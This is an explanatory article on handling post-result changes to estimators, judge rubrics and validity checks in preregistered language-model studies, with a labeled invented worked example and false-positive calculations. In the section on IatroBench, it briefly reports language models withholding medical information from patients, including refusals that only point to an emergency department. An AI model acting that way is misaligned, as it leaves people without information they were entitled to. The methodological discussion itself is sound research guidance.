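# Changing an Estimator or Validity Check After the Results in a Preregistered Language-Model Study

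## How a preregistered language-model study reaches a verdict

Preregistering a study means recording its hypotheses, measurements and decision rules, with a date, before the results they govern exist. Registration has long been required for clinical trials. The social sciences adopted preregistration after a run of failed replications. In a 2015 project that repeated earlier studies, 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant result but only 36% of the repetitions did, as Vaccaro recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). Researchers who run experiments on large language models now preregister too, but sometimes the results show that a measurement was faulty, and no plan fully settles in advance what to do then. The researchers have to decide whether to change the measurement, knowing how the change will affect their finding.

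A researcher who already has the data can defend many choices, such as which answers to exclude or how to score them, and different choices can give different findings. Choices made at that point tend to favour the finding the researcher hoped for, whether or not the researcher intends it. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes how preregistration counters this. Researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan where others can find it, and later report every analysis they planned. They can still report unexpected findings. According to the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs a large public registry of such plans, the main goal is to let readers tell what a team set out to test from what it discovered along the way.

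### From prompt to verdict

A study starts from an *estimand*, the quantity to be estimated, defined separately from the method used to compute it. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wanted to know how much more medical information language models leave out when a patient asks than when a doctor does. The benchmark has 60 clinical scenarios, 44 of which form matched pairs, with one version written as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's consultation. Each scenario is a *prompt*, the text a model receives, and researchers store the *output*, the text the model returns. In the main run, six models produced 3,600 outputs.

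Text cannot be averaged, so a *scorer* turns each output into a label or a number. The scorer may be a few lines of code, a human coding rule, or a second language model, usually called a judge. Gringras used two judge models to rate how much necessary information an answer left out, from 0 to 4. On the 767 answers that both judges rated, the first gave an average of 1.06 and the second 0.15. Of the 551 answers that the first rated at 1 or more, the second rated 477 at zero. The two judges had different instructions. The second judge's rubric capped the score at 1 for any answer that offered the user at least one workable path forward, and a refusal that points to an emergency department can meet that condition. Two physicians who applied the same rubric to 100 answers agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Such agreement tests whether a judge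 applies a rubric as people would, but not whether the rubric measures the estimand.

The *estimator* is the procedure that computes a value for the estimand, and its uncertainty, from the scores. Gringras subtracts the score in the doctor version from the score in the patient version and averages over pairs. Rules for excluding data are also part of the estimator and can matter more than the formula. One model, GPT-5.2, returned some empty outputs, nearly all of them to doctors. Scoring those outputs as the worst possible omission gives a gap of −0.52, which would mean that doctors get less than patients, while excluding them gives +0.41. The registration had excluded empty outputs, so the sign did not depend on a choice made after seeing the results.

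A *validity check*, which many papers call a gate, is a test that the data or instrument must pass before anyone may interpret the main result. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of how assigned identities affect the programs that models write, has a difficulty gate that stops the run if the baseline pass rate on a task falls outside a set band. Other checks compare a judge's labels with human ones.

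*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a randomized study of how models translate written theories into code, preregistered that it would judge whether a run was valid before judging whether the results supported the hypothesis. It chose this order because a failed run can produce figures indistinguishable from a true finding of no effect, even though those figures are not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The fixed order also prevents researchers from deciding, after seeing the results, whether a problem invalidates the run or is only minor.

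The study then compares each result and validity check with its *threshold*, the value it must reach to pass. The registered decision rule turns those passes and failures into a *verdict*: supported, not supported or uninterpretable. The theory-translation study even froze the sentences its authors could write under each outcome.

### Deviations, amendments and open choices

The *freeze* is the moment after which a plan, script or dataset may change only by a recorded amendment. A *deviation* is any difference between what the authors registered and what they did, whatever the reason and whenever they decided on it. For example, the registered document of *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) specifies three repetitions of each condition (1,440 runs), but the study ran only two (960 runs). A pilot calculation of the required sample size led to this cut, so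 the main results did not influence it.

An *amendment* is a dated addition to the frozen plan that leaves the original text in place. Its value depends on what the team had seen when they wrote it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, lists seventeen amendments and sorts them by whether any model data existed at the time. Some were written before there was any data, and others "before computation", when outputs had been saved but nobody had yet run the analysis in question. Zhang and Yang (2026), who froze their study *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* in six stages, also logged seventeen amendments and report that they documented each one before unblinding the result it affected. A *post-result* change is one the team decided on after any member had seen the result it affects, and it remains a post-result change even if the team records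 it as a dated amendment.

The Center for Open Science treats changes to a preregistered plan differently once data analysis has started, and it counts even summary statistics as analysis. Before then, it encourages authors to file a new plan that links to the old one. Afterward, the usual course is to report the original analysis and label anything new as exploratory, though the Center allows exceptions where the planned analysis would be uninterpretable.

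A study may also include an *unregistered step*, which the plan never mentioned. Bakker and colleagues describe a researcher who forgets to specify a rule for excluding observations and notices only after the data are in that one is needed. Comparing the plan with the paper reveals no contradiction, but the choice is still data-dependent. Such gaps often occur. Bakker and colleagues graded 106 preregistrations on how tightly they restricted 29 common choices. Those written on a form with 26 detailed questions were more restrictive than those written on a loose form, but neither form eliminated every gap. In a language-model study, the sentence "a judge model will label the answers" leaves open the judge's instructions, its version, and what happens when it refuses or returns something unreadable. Vaccaro proposes a template in which authors commit to all of these.

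### Why reanalysis is cheap

Vaccaro estimates that running one more configuration of a language-model experiment takes seconds and costs cents. Rescoring is easier still, because a new scorer can process a few hundred stored answers in minutes without rerunning the model under study. By contrast, a flawed questionnaire in a study with human participants often means recruiting again.

Saving the models' raw text helps when the scorer is at fault. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) collected 248,400 simulated investment decisions from language models, of which 251 did not follow the required format. One model's failures clustered in particular experimental conditions, so dropping them would have biased that model's estimate upward. Because the raw text had been saved, one fixed parsing rule could recover every decision.

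The same convenience helps a researcher who is looking for a particular answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of models as text annotators, found that when no true difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt still produced a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of hypotheses. Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that cost used to restrain this kind of search and no longer does, which seems right.

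A dated plan is also weaker evidence in a language-model study than it is elsewhere. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a researcher can try prompts on a released model, keep the one that works and register afterwards. They propose registering first and then running the study on the next eligible model released. In their test, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model. Their proposal removes much of the advantage of tuning before registration, but it does little about tuning afterwards, because a researcher can rescore the new model's stored answers as easily as any others.

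A language model used as a judge can change when its maker updates it, which makes it harder to distinguish repair from search. Zhang and Yang had successive versions of the same judge score one frozen set of research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores were the same value, although the judge still wrote a distinct rationale for each proposal. The same update did not have this effect on scores for a set of code reviews. A judge that worked in another study, or in an earlier version, therefore needs to be checked again on the material it will score.

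Hosted models run on a provider's servers, and researchers reach them only by name. The provider may change the weights, the default instructions, the software that runs the model or the way it splits text into units without changing that name, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). Facchini sent byte-identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect was about four fifths as large in the second run, and Facchini could not establish which change on the provider's side was responsible. Rerunning prompts may therefore test a different model, whereas rescoring stored outputs applies a new scoring method to the same observations. A team that kept no raw outputs can only rerun the prompts.

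### An invented example

The following study and its numbers are invented. A team wants to know whether a language model goes along with false claims more often when the user claims expertise. The team writes 400 questions, each containing a false claim, and asks each one once with a line stating that the user is an expert and once without it, which produces 800 stored answers. A judge model labels whether each answer agrees with the false claim. Under the registered text, "partly agrees" counts as agreement.

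The estimator is the share of answers that agree when the expert line is present minus the share that agree when it is absent. The plan counts the hypothesis as supported if this difference is at least 5 percentage points. As a validity check, a human coder labels 100 of the answers, and Cohen's kappa between the human and judge labels must be at least 0.80. If kappa is lower, the main result is uninterpretable.

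Agreement rises from 27% (108 of 400) to 31% (124 of 400), a difference of 4 points with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error comes from changes within questions. If, say, 40 questions moved to agreement when the expert line appeared and 24 moved away from it, the net change is 16 questions, or 4 points, with a standard error of about 2 points. A conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 8 points, which includes the 5-point threshold. But the registered rule uses only the estimate, and the main test fails because 4 points is below the threshold.

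The validity check gives these counts:

| | Judge: agrees | Judge: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: agrees | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Human: does not | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Human and judge gave the same label to 86 answers out of 100. That sounds high, but most answers do not agree with the false claim, and two coders who both say "does not" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

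kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rates. The human chose "agrees" for 30% of the answers and the judge for 20%, so both would choose it by chance 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 of the time. Both would choose "does not" 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.62, and with observed agreement of 0.86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

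A threshold of 0.80 is demanding but achievable. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) compared two judge models with a human coder on a sample chosen for its difficulty and found agreement of 0.80 for one model and 0.66 for the other. The two physicians in Gringras's study reached only 0.58 with each other, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

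The hypothetical team set its threshold at 0.80 before it had any data, and the result of 0.63 is below it. Under the registered rule, the verdict is "uninterpretable", and the 4-point rise does not count for or against the hypothesis. The human and the judge coded 14 answers differently, and in 12 of those only the human counted the answer as agreement.

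## What separates a correction from a change of standard

Suppose the team in the invented study reads the 12 answers that only the human counted as agreement and finds that the judge labeled ten of them "partly agrees". The judge could choose "agrees", "partly agrees" or "does not agree", and a script then reduced these three labels to two. The script counted "partly agrees" as disagreement, but the registered text counts it as agreement, so the team had been computing a different quantity from the one it registered.

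Fixing the script would be a *correction*, a change that makes the study measure the registered estimand without changing the standard of success. A *change of standard* alters the threshold or decision rule the team uses to judge the result. Either can turn a failed study into a successful one, so readers can't tell them apart by their effect on the verdict.

### Repairing the invented example

The team changes one line of the script and reruns it on the judge's stored labels. Among the 100 answers that the human also coded, 11 change from "does not" to "agrees". Ten of those now match the human's label, and the other no longer does.

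| | Judge: agrees | Judge: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: agrees | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Human: does not | 3 | 67 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Observed agreement is now 0.95. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.31 + 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.576, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.374 / 0.424 = 0.88, and the validity check passes.

Across all 800 answers, the repair adds 28 agreements without the expert line and 40 with it, which brings the rates to 34% (136 of 400) and 41% (164 of 400), a difference of 7 points. Both verdicts change. The study is now interpretable and the hypothesis is supported, with the thresholds still at 0.80 and 5 points. If the standard error is still about 2 points, the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 11 and still includes 5, but the registered rule uses only the estimate.

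Suppose instead that the team leaves the script alone and lowers the thresholds to 0.60 and 4 points. The old kappa of 0.63 and the old rise of 4 points both pass. The verdicts flip as before, but the script still misses 12 of the 30 answers that the human counted as agreement. The team could perhaps have defended these thresholds if it had registered them at the start, but it chose them after seeing the results.

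A registered choice can also turn out to be worse than an alternative without being an error. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, specified in advance the site inside each model where it would run its tests. For one model, Gemma, that site turned out not to be the best. The study ran the test there anyway and let the result stand, because its rules prohibited revising the plan after seeing held-out data. A better site might have given a stronger result, but the registered site gave the measurement the plan had named, so there was nothing to correct.

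### Validity and severity

Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, describes five occasions when a researcher may need to depart from a plan. One is an unforeseen event, such as a provider withdrawing a model halfway through data collection. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), four preregistered studies around a longevity-tuned language model, the physical graphics processor changed during one study, and a preregistered recheck found no difference. Another of the five occasions is an error in the plan, such as a mistyped word that changes the meaning of a sentence. The plan may also lack information, such as a rule for unreadable answers.

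The remaining occasions arise when the data contradict something the plan assumed. The assumption may belong to a statistical test. Student's t-test, for instance, assumes that two groups have equal variance, and a researcher who finds that they do not may switch to Welch's version, which does not need that assumption. Or it may be an *auxiliary hypothesis*, a claim that the study relies on but did not set out to test. In the invented study, one such claim is that the judge can recognise agreement with a false statement. A failed validity check is often evidence against a claim of this kind.

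The faulty script is a simpler case than these. The plan was right but the code did not implement it correctly, so the original run deviated from the plan and the repair removes that deviation. The repair is still a post-result change, because the team knew both results when it decided to make it.

Lakens evaluates a deviation by its effect on the validity of the inference and the severity of the test. An inference is valid here if the conclusion follows from what the study measured. Severity is a concept from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, who explains in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) that a claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Deviations can increase or reduce severity. In the invented study, lowering the thresholds makes the test easier to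 pass whether or not the hypothesis is true, and it doesn't fix the faulty measurement. Repairing the script improves validity, but its effect on severity depends on how much freedom the team had in choosing the repair. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, objects that even well-motivated deviations raise the rate of false findings by an unknown amount.

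A team can find a fault by studying its own results without weakening the test. Mayo once worked out what kind of car had dented hers by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. She used the dent both to form the hypothesis and to test it, but a different kind of fin could hardly have left that shape. She makes the same point about the 1919 eclipse test of Einstein's prediction about the deflection of light, where researchers used the same blurred data to identify a possible source of the blur and to test that explanation. A scoring fault can be just as demonstrable. The invented team examined its script because of the 12 answers, but anyone can confirm the fault by comparing the script with the registered text.

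### Six questions to ask of a repair

A team that claims that a change improves validity has to show that something was wrong and that the preregistered plan specifies what would be right. To keep the test severe, the team must also show that it did not use the repair to select a result. These requirements lead to six questions, some of which a reader can answer from published files.

| Question | What a reader needs to check it |
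|---|---|
| Can the team show the defect without pointing to the result? | The original code and inputs with known answers |
| Does the frozen text identify the intended quantity? | The frozen text and evidence of its date |
| Does the defect dictate one repair, or several? | The raw outputs, to try the alternatives |
| Does the repair apply to every condition and hypothesis? | Both versions of the code and the full list of registered hypotheses |
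| Is the threshold untouched? | The frozen decision rule and an account of how the team chose the number |
| Would the authors have made the change had the result gone the other way? | No file settles this, though a record of what the team had seen helps |

The best way to demonstrate a defect in an estimator or validity check is to run it on planted data, which a team constructs so that it knows the right answer. The invented team can feed its script ten labels reading "partly agrees". The script should return ten agreements under the registered text, but it returns none. Someone who has never seen the study's results would also conclude that the script is wrong. A smaller effect than expected doesn't demonstrate a defect, because the hypothesis may simply be wrong.

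Planted data can be less exact than this and still be useful. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of automated decisions on bank complaints, a language model edited 200 complaints in three ways meant to preserve their wording and tone. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, another recast the problem as the writer's own mistake, and a third multiplied every dollar amount by ten. The first two edits should push a decision in a known direction, but by an unknown amount. A test like that could expose an analysis with its sign reversed, but it could easily miss one that lost a third of the cases.

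**Finding the intended quantity.** The invented team's registration settles how to count "partly agrees". If it had said only that a judge would "label whether each answer agrees", the script's reading and the opposite one would have been equally faithful, and switching between them would have been a choice rather than a correction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) identified two readings of one frozen sentence. It adopted a reading that raised the number of claims below a planning threshold from one of 12 to five, and later withdrew that reading.

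A written plan is stronger evidence of what researchers intended than their memory is. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) give an example from their own study of personality in rural and urban areas. The plan sorted counties into three ordered groups but did not specify whether the model should treat the groups as a number or as separate categories. The first author ran the model with a number before realising that the original intention had been to use categories. The team reported the categorical results and noted that the numeric version gave the same pattern. They classed the decision as an unregistered step because the plan had not specified it, even though they knew what they had intended.

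Only one change makes the invented script follow the registered text. If the judge itself had failed to recognise partial agreement, the team could rewrite its instructions, add examples, switch to another judge or have people code everything, and each option would give somewhat different labels. The team could also keep rewriting the instructions until kappa on the same 100 answers passed 0.80, but those answers would then have helped to build the scorer and could no longer test it independently.

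When a defect could be repaired in several ways, other researchers can consider which alternative analyses would have been plausible and defensible and what results they give, as Lakens suggests according to Rubin. Stored outputs make this practical in a language-model study. The team's choice of repair matters little if every reasonable one leads to the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the team knows that the original result was wrong but not which result is right.

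A repair has to be applied everywhere the error occurs. If the invented team recoded "partly agrees" only where the expert line was present, it would compare the new 41% with the old 27% and report a rise of 14 points, twice the correct figure. If the study had also asked whether agreement was more common on medical questions than on historical ones, the team would have to rescore that comparison too, even if doing so eliminated a finding it liked.

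A uniform rule can still affect conditions unequally. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* used one frozen rule to decide which cases counted in a test of whether intervening inside a model could steer its answer. The rule left 25 cases for one model and 163 for another. Likewise, the invented repair moved 40 answers in one condition and 28 in the other. A reader should therefore check whether the rule itself differed between conditions.

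**Leaving the threshold unchanged.** Willroth and Atherton classify changes to the estimator or to how a variable is computed separately from changes to the inferential criteria. They place deviations on a spectrum from strictly necessary to completely arbitrary, and their example of an arbitrary one is changing the significance level or moving from a two-sided to a one-sided test. With a symmetric test, moving to a one-sided test turns a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04 if the effect lies in the predicted direction, even though the data and the measurement are the same.

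A team can also change the standard without setting a new threshold. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had planned two validity checks, requiring 95% of answers to be judged correct and 95% agreement with the scorer. A human audit gave 57% and 70%. The authors kept the scorer and replaced both checks with a commitment to report the figures. They had not yet given any model a test item, so the main results could not have influenced them, but they had seen the results of the checks they were removing. For those checks, this was a post-result change of standard, and the authors disclosed it as an amendment.

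The script repair could have hurt the invented team's hypothesis. If the pattern had been the opposite, with 40 of the "partly agrees" answers appearing without the expert line and 28 with it, the same line of code would have given 37% and 38%, a rise of 1 point. Nothing in the repair favours either outcome. The decision to look for a fault can still be biased, because people usually search harder for errors in a result that disappoints them. In the invented study, a failed validity check prompted the search, and it would have failed whichever way the main result went. But if kappa had been 0.81 and the rise 6 points, the team might never have opened the script.

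Rubin discusses a case from Mayo and the statistician David Cox that shows why it is hard to judge a change without considering the motive. A researcher plans to fit a straight line to two variables but fits one to their logarithms instead. The p-value needs an adjustment if the researcher tried both and kept the more significant result, but Mayo and Cox see no need for one if the data showed that the logarithms follow a straight line more closely. Often both are true, and only the researcher knows which reason came first. The Center for Open Science considers it nearly impossible to determine whether a decision was independent of the outcome once analysis has begun.

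Authors can reduce how much readers have to take on trust. *What Does a Harness Repair?* records the date, reason and rule for every exception, along with the outputs its authors had seen at the time. They decided, before reading the study's outputs, how to report one model's failure to commit to answers, and they kept the frozen scorer as the primary one. Such a log makes the claim more specific, but it is still the authors' own account. As Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* (2025) points out, ordinary preregistration offers no way to document when and why a researcher deviated, so readers have to take the researcher's word for it.

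Poor records can also prevent readers from checking what a study did. In one part of *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, the authors last sealed their scoring rules 4 minutes and 17 seconds after scoring began, when seven of the eight units already had scores. They cannot recover the two earlier versions, so nobody can tell whether the rules changed between versions. The paper labels the resulting verdict unverified and does not claim preregistration for it.

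### When the registered text and code disagree

The invented team registered its rule in words. Many teams also freeze their analysis code, which can then contradict the text. Code is exact, since a script has to do something definite with every label, but errors in it can go unnoticed, and it rarely explains what its author was trying to measure. The text should therefore prevail where it specifies the quantity, and the team should correct the code to match. The frozen code is the best record of the plan where the text leaves something out. The registration should state which one prevails, because a team that chooses after seeing both results has two chances of success.

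*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of training models to reply in the user's own variety of a language, had a mild conflict between its registration and its analysis. The study measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data to see how much the estimate varies. The registration specified drawing within each type of task, but the analysis drew from all requests together. Rerunning the bootstrap as registered left all ten of the contrasts in question above zero, with intervals between 0.93 and 1.02 times as wide as before. Reporting both versions was enough because they led to the same conclusion. If they had disagreed, the conclusion should have come from the registered version.

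Sometimes the mistake is in the text of the preregistered plan. In another of Willroth and Atherton's examples, the written plan was to divide age by ten so that each coefficient would describe change over a decade. This step was included because of a miscommunication within the team, and they left age in years. They had access to the data by then but did not yet know the results, and dividing by ten changes only the units of the coefficients. For more consequential mistakes, a team needs evidence from the frozen files that the text was wrong, such as a hypothesis that makes sense under only one reading.

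The contradiction is easier to catch before registration. Willroth and Atherton advise researchers to draft the analysis code before registering and, if possible, to run it on simulated data. Testing the invented script on a single simulated "partly agrees" would have revealed the contradiction.

### When the threshold depends on the faulty scorer

A threshold sometimes has to change for the standard to stay the same. The simplest case is a change of units. If a plan requires a coefficient of at least 0.2 per decade and the analysis measures time in years, the equivalent threshold is 0.02 per year. Keeping 0.2 would make the test ten times as demanding.

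Faulty scoring usually does more than change units. Suppose, as a variation on the invented study, that the team had run a pilot that added an irrelevant line about the weather to each question. Under the faulty script, that line raised agreement by 3 points. The registration set the threshold at the pilot figure plus 2 points, which gave 5. When the team rescores the pilot with the repaired script, the weather line raises agreement by 6 points. The registered formula now gives a threshold of 8, and the corrected rise of 7 points falls short. Keeping the threshold at 5 would compare a corrected result with a threshold calculated from faulty scores.

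Changing the threshold in this variation does not change the standard, because the registration fixed the formula and the team recalculated the threshold from pilot data alone. Without a recorded formula, the team cannot recalculate the threshold. It may remember that 5 points "seemed comfortably above the noise", but several new thresholds would fit that description, and the team now knows which of them its result would pass. The sensible course is to give the verdict at the registered 5 points, disclose that the number came from faulty scores, and show how the result compares with the rescored pilot. The kappa threshold of 0.80 does not have this problem, because the team did not derive it from the pilot.

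### When a threshold is impossible to meet or to fail

A team may discover that no result could have met its threshold, as in the faulty version of the invented study. The human labelled 30 answers as agreement and the script labelled 20, so the two could have matched on at most 20 agreements and 70 disagreements, or 90 answers in all. The highest possible kappa was therefore (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.74, which is below the threshold of 0.80. The threshold was impossible to meet because the script labelled too few answers as agreement. A team that missed this might conclude that 0.80 was unreasonable and lower it. After the repair, the totals are 30 and 31, and the highest possible kappa rises to 0.98.

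If the scorer is sound but the threshold still cannot be reached, the plan contains an error. The team may be able to prove this, for instance by showing that agreement without the expert line is already 97%, which makes a 5-point rise impossible. The proof does not determine how to fix the error. The team could lower the threshold to 2 points, measure the rise as a share of the maximum possible rise, or write harder questions. Applying any new threshold to the existing answers is a change of standard, even if it is well justified, and the team should report the registered verdict beside any conclusion it draws from the new threshold.

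Rules for keeping data can also be nearly impossible to satisfy. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* had planned to drop any test case on which the human decision and the answer key differed, even if they differed only in the clauses that decided the outcome. That would have left 6 of 60 cases and badly weakened the study. The paper instead kept the cases where only the clauses differed, and recorded the change before any model saw a test item. The new rule admits cases originally considered unfit, but the paper lists them so that readers can see how the results change without them.

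A check that nothing can fail is harder to notice because it never causes trouble. Suppose a plan requires readable labels for at least 95% of answers, but the script silently turns every unreadable label into "does not agree". The share of readable labels is then always 100%. The team can expose the problem with planted data, since even a file of random characters will pass. Passing this check is no evidence that the labels were readable, so the team should report the study as though it had never included the check. If the team can count the unreadable labels in the stored outputs, applying the registered 95% threshold to the true figure is a correction. If no stored record distinguishes those labels from the rest, the team needs a different check and will be choosing it after seeing the results. A stricter check can make the test more severe if it makes the team's own hypothesis harder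 to support. But if the team hoped to find no effect, a stricter requirement on the effect would favor its hypothesis.

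## How a post-result change affects the chance of a false finding

A study's *false-positive rate* is how often the team would report support for a false hypothesis if it repeated the whole study many times. The rate is fixed if the team follows a fixed rule, but if the team may change the rule after seeing results, the rate depends on what the team would change and which results would prompt the change.

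### Moving the threshold

Suppose that the claim of expertise has no effect on the model in the invented study. The standard error is 2 points, so the registered threshold of 5 points is 2.5 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce an estimate at least that high in 0.6% of such studies. It would produce an estimate of at least 4 points in 2.3% of them and at least 3 points in 6.7%.

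The chance that a reported finding is false depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The table assumes that one in ten is true and that a true effect is 7 points.

| Threshold | No effect, study passes | 7-point effect, study passes | Share of supported findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.6% | 84% | 6% |
| 4 points | 2.3% | 93% | 18% |
| 3 points | 6.7% | 98% | 38% |
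| Anything above zero | 50% | almost 100% | 82% |

The last row describes a team that lets its threshold follow whatever positive estimate it gets.

The invented team got 4 points and lowered its threshold to 4. Its false-positive rate is 2.3% only if it would never have gone lower. If it would also have accepted an estimate of 3 points, 6.7% of studies with no effect would pass. If it would have accepted any rise, half of them would pass. A team with any of these three policies would publish the same paper from the same data. The rate depends on the whole procedure, including what the team would have done with data it never saw, so readers can't calculate it from the published numbers.

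Switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test after seeing the results also raises the chance of a false finding. When there is no effect, a two-sided test at the 5% level wrongly supports a predicted increase 2.5% of the time. If a team switches to a one-sided test at the same level whenever the estimate is in the predicted direction but not significant, that rate doubles to 5%.

### Trying a second estimator when the first one fails

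Suppose now that the team keeps its threshold but has another way to compute the result, and uses it only if the registered one disappoints. Let *a* be the false-positive rate of each estimator alone, and let *q* be the chance that a disappointing result leads the team to a defensible alternative. Then

false-positive rate = a + q × P(first fails and second passes)

The first term counts the studies in which the registered estimator passes and the team stops. The second counts the studies in which the registered estimator fails but the alternative passes.

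If a = 0.05 and q = 1, the team tries the alternative after every disappointing result. When the two estimators err independently, the first fails and the second passes in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of studies, so the total chance of a false finding is 9.75%. Two estimators applied to the same stored answers are seldom independent, however. At a correlation of 0.8, a numerical calculation for one-sided tests on normally distributed estimates shows that only the second estimator passes in about 2.5% of studies, for a total of about 7.5%. For two-sided tests, the total is 7.8%. If the team tries the alternative after only half of the disappointing results, the one-sided totals fall to 7.4% for independent estimators and 6.3% for correlated ones.

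The chance of a false finding rises with the number of alternatives tried. If there is no real effect and any of *k* independent tests may count as success, the chance is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*, where *a* is the significance threshold. At a threshold of 5%, that is 14% for three tests and 40% for ten. Correlation between the tests reduces these figures, but a team that keeps rewriting a judge's instructions can easily make more than three attempts.

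A post-result change can raise the chance of a false finding even when the team acts in good faith. Each alternative may be as good as the registered estimator, and a team that stops at the first one that produces a finding may sincerely believe that the earlier one was inferior. The chance rises because teams look for an alternative only when the first attempt fails.

### Looking for faults only after a disappointing result

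Unlike an alternative analysis, a real fault in the scoring ought to be fixed. But a team that fixes only real faults can still publish many false findings if it looks for faults only when a result is disappointing.

Consider a hypothetical set of 10,000 studies like the invented one, all with a true effect of zero, a standard error of 2 points and a threshold of 5. Each has a real scoring fault, which adds 2 points to the estimate in half the studies and subtracts 2 in the rest. Any team that looks for the fault finds it and repairs it perfectly.

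| When the team looks for the fault | False findings, fault adds 2 points | False findings, fault subtracts 2 points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Never | 334 | 1 | 335 |
| Only when the result falls short | 334 | 31 | 365 |

Checking for faults only when a result fails to support the hypothesis produces about six times as many false findings as always checking, and slightly more than never checking. Faults that hurt the hypothesis get corrected, while those that helped it remain because nobody had a reason to check the results they inflated. Each correction in the resulting papers would fix a real fault, so a reviewer who examined the corrections one by one would find nothing wrong.

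A team that hopes to find no effect has the opposite bias. It will search for faults after a positive result and leave uncorrected the faults that hide real effects.

The hypothetical team began its search because a validity check failed. A team that inspected its scorer because its result was 4 points instead of 5 would belong in the table's last row.

### A p-value that moved while its data stayed the same

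Errors can also arise in how a study computes uncertainty. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave language models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, and compared each patient's pain rating and opioid decision with those for a white man. Between two interim runs of the analysis, one adjusted p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044, crossing the usual 0.05 threshold, although the data had not changed. They had not preregistered the study, so this did not break a frozen rule.

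For each comparison, the script took the average difference between the two patients in each case. If identity makes no difference, each of these differences is as likely to be positive as negative, so the script repeatedly flipped their signs at random. The p-value is the share of these random patterns that gave an average at least as far from zero as the real one. The larger of the study's two sets had 50 cases and therefore 2^50 possible patterns, too many to try, so the script sampled 10,000. It drew the patterns for all comparisons from one shared stream of random numbers. Adding a newly finished model to the analysis therefore changed which patterns the other comparisons received, which shifted their p-values.

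The correction for multiple testing made the shift larger. The study used the Holm procedure, which in a family of seven comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. An adjusted change of 0.020 can therefore come from a raw change of about 0.003. With 10,000 sampled patterns, a raw p-value near 0.007 has a standard error of about 0.0008. A raw change of 0.003 is therefore unsurprising among 1,386 comparisons.

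Young and Matthews now start each comparison from its own random seed, derived from that comparison's data, and draw 200,000 patterns, which reduces the standard error to about 0.0002. This leaves less room to select a favorable seed. If the exact adjusted value were 0.054, a run with 10,000 patterns would fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time, and a team that tried five seeds would have a 77% chance of seeing at least one "significant" result. With 200,000 patterns, a single run would fall below 0.05 about 0.2% of the time.

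The authors made this change after seeing the p-value cross the 0.05 threshold, so it is a post-result change, but it is easy to defend. A p-value that changes when someone adds an unrelated model is wrong, whether it rises or falls. The fix applied to every comparison in that part of the study and left the threshold unchanged. Other reasonable fixes would have given nearly the same answer, because using more patterns brings any version closer to the same exact value. The main conclusion did not depend on the fix, since none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the study-wide correction. The public repository holds only the final version of the code, so anyone who wants to compare it with the old version needs the authors' help.

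### Can anyone still know the rate?

The calculations above assumed values for *q* and *k*, which no one knows in a real study. Rubin bases an objection to flexible preregistration on this fact.

Rubin starts from what the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called *forking paths*. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) says a path forks when a result in one sample leads a researcher to a test that a different result would not have prompted. For example, a researcher might plan Student's t-test but switch to Welch's version after finding unequal variances. If the study were repeated many times, some samples would get one test and some the other. Other samples would have other unexpected features, each of which could reasonably lead to another test. The number of tests in the procedure, *k* in the formula, is therefore unknown. Rubin concludes that a preregistration that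 permits such deviations makes severity no easier to evaluate than no preregistration would.

This argument applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researchers would have deviated had the data surprised them. Most researchers probably would have. Rubin cites reviews of psychology in which 59% to 93% of preregistered studies deviated from their plans at least once, and puts the average across five fields at about three quarters.

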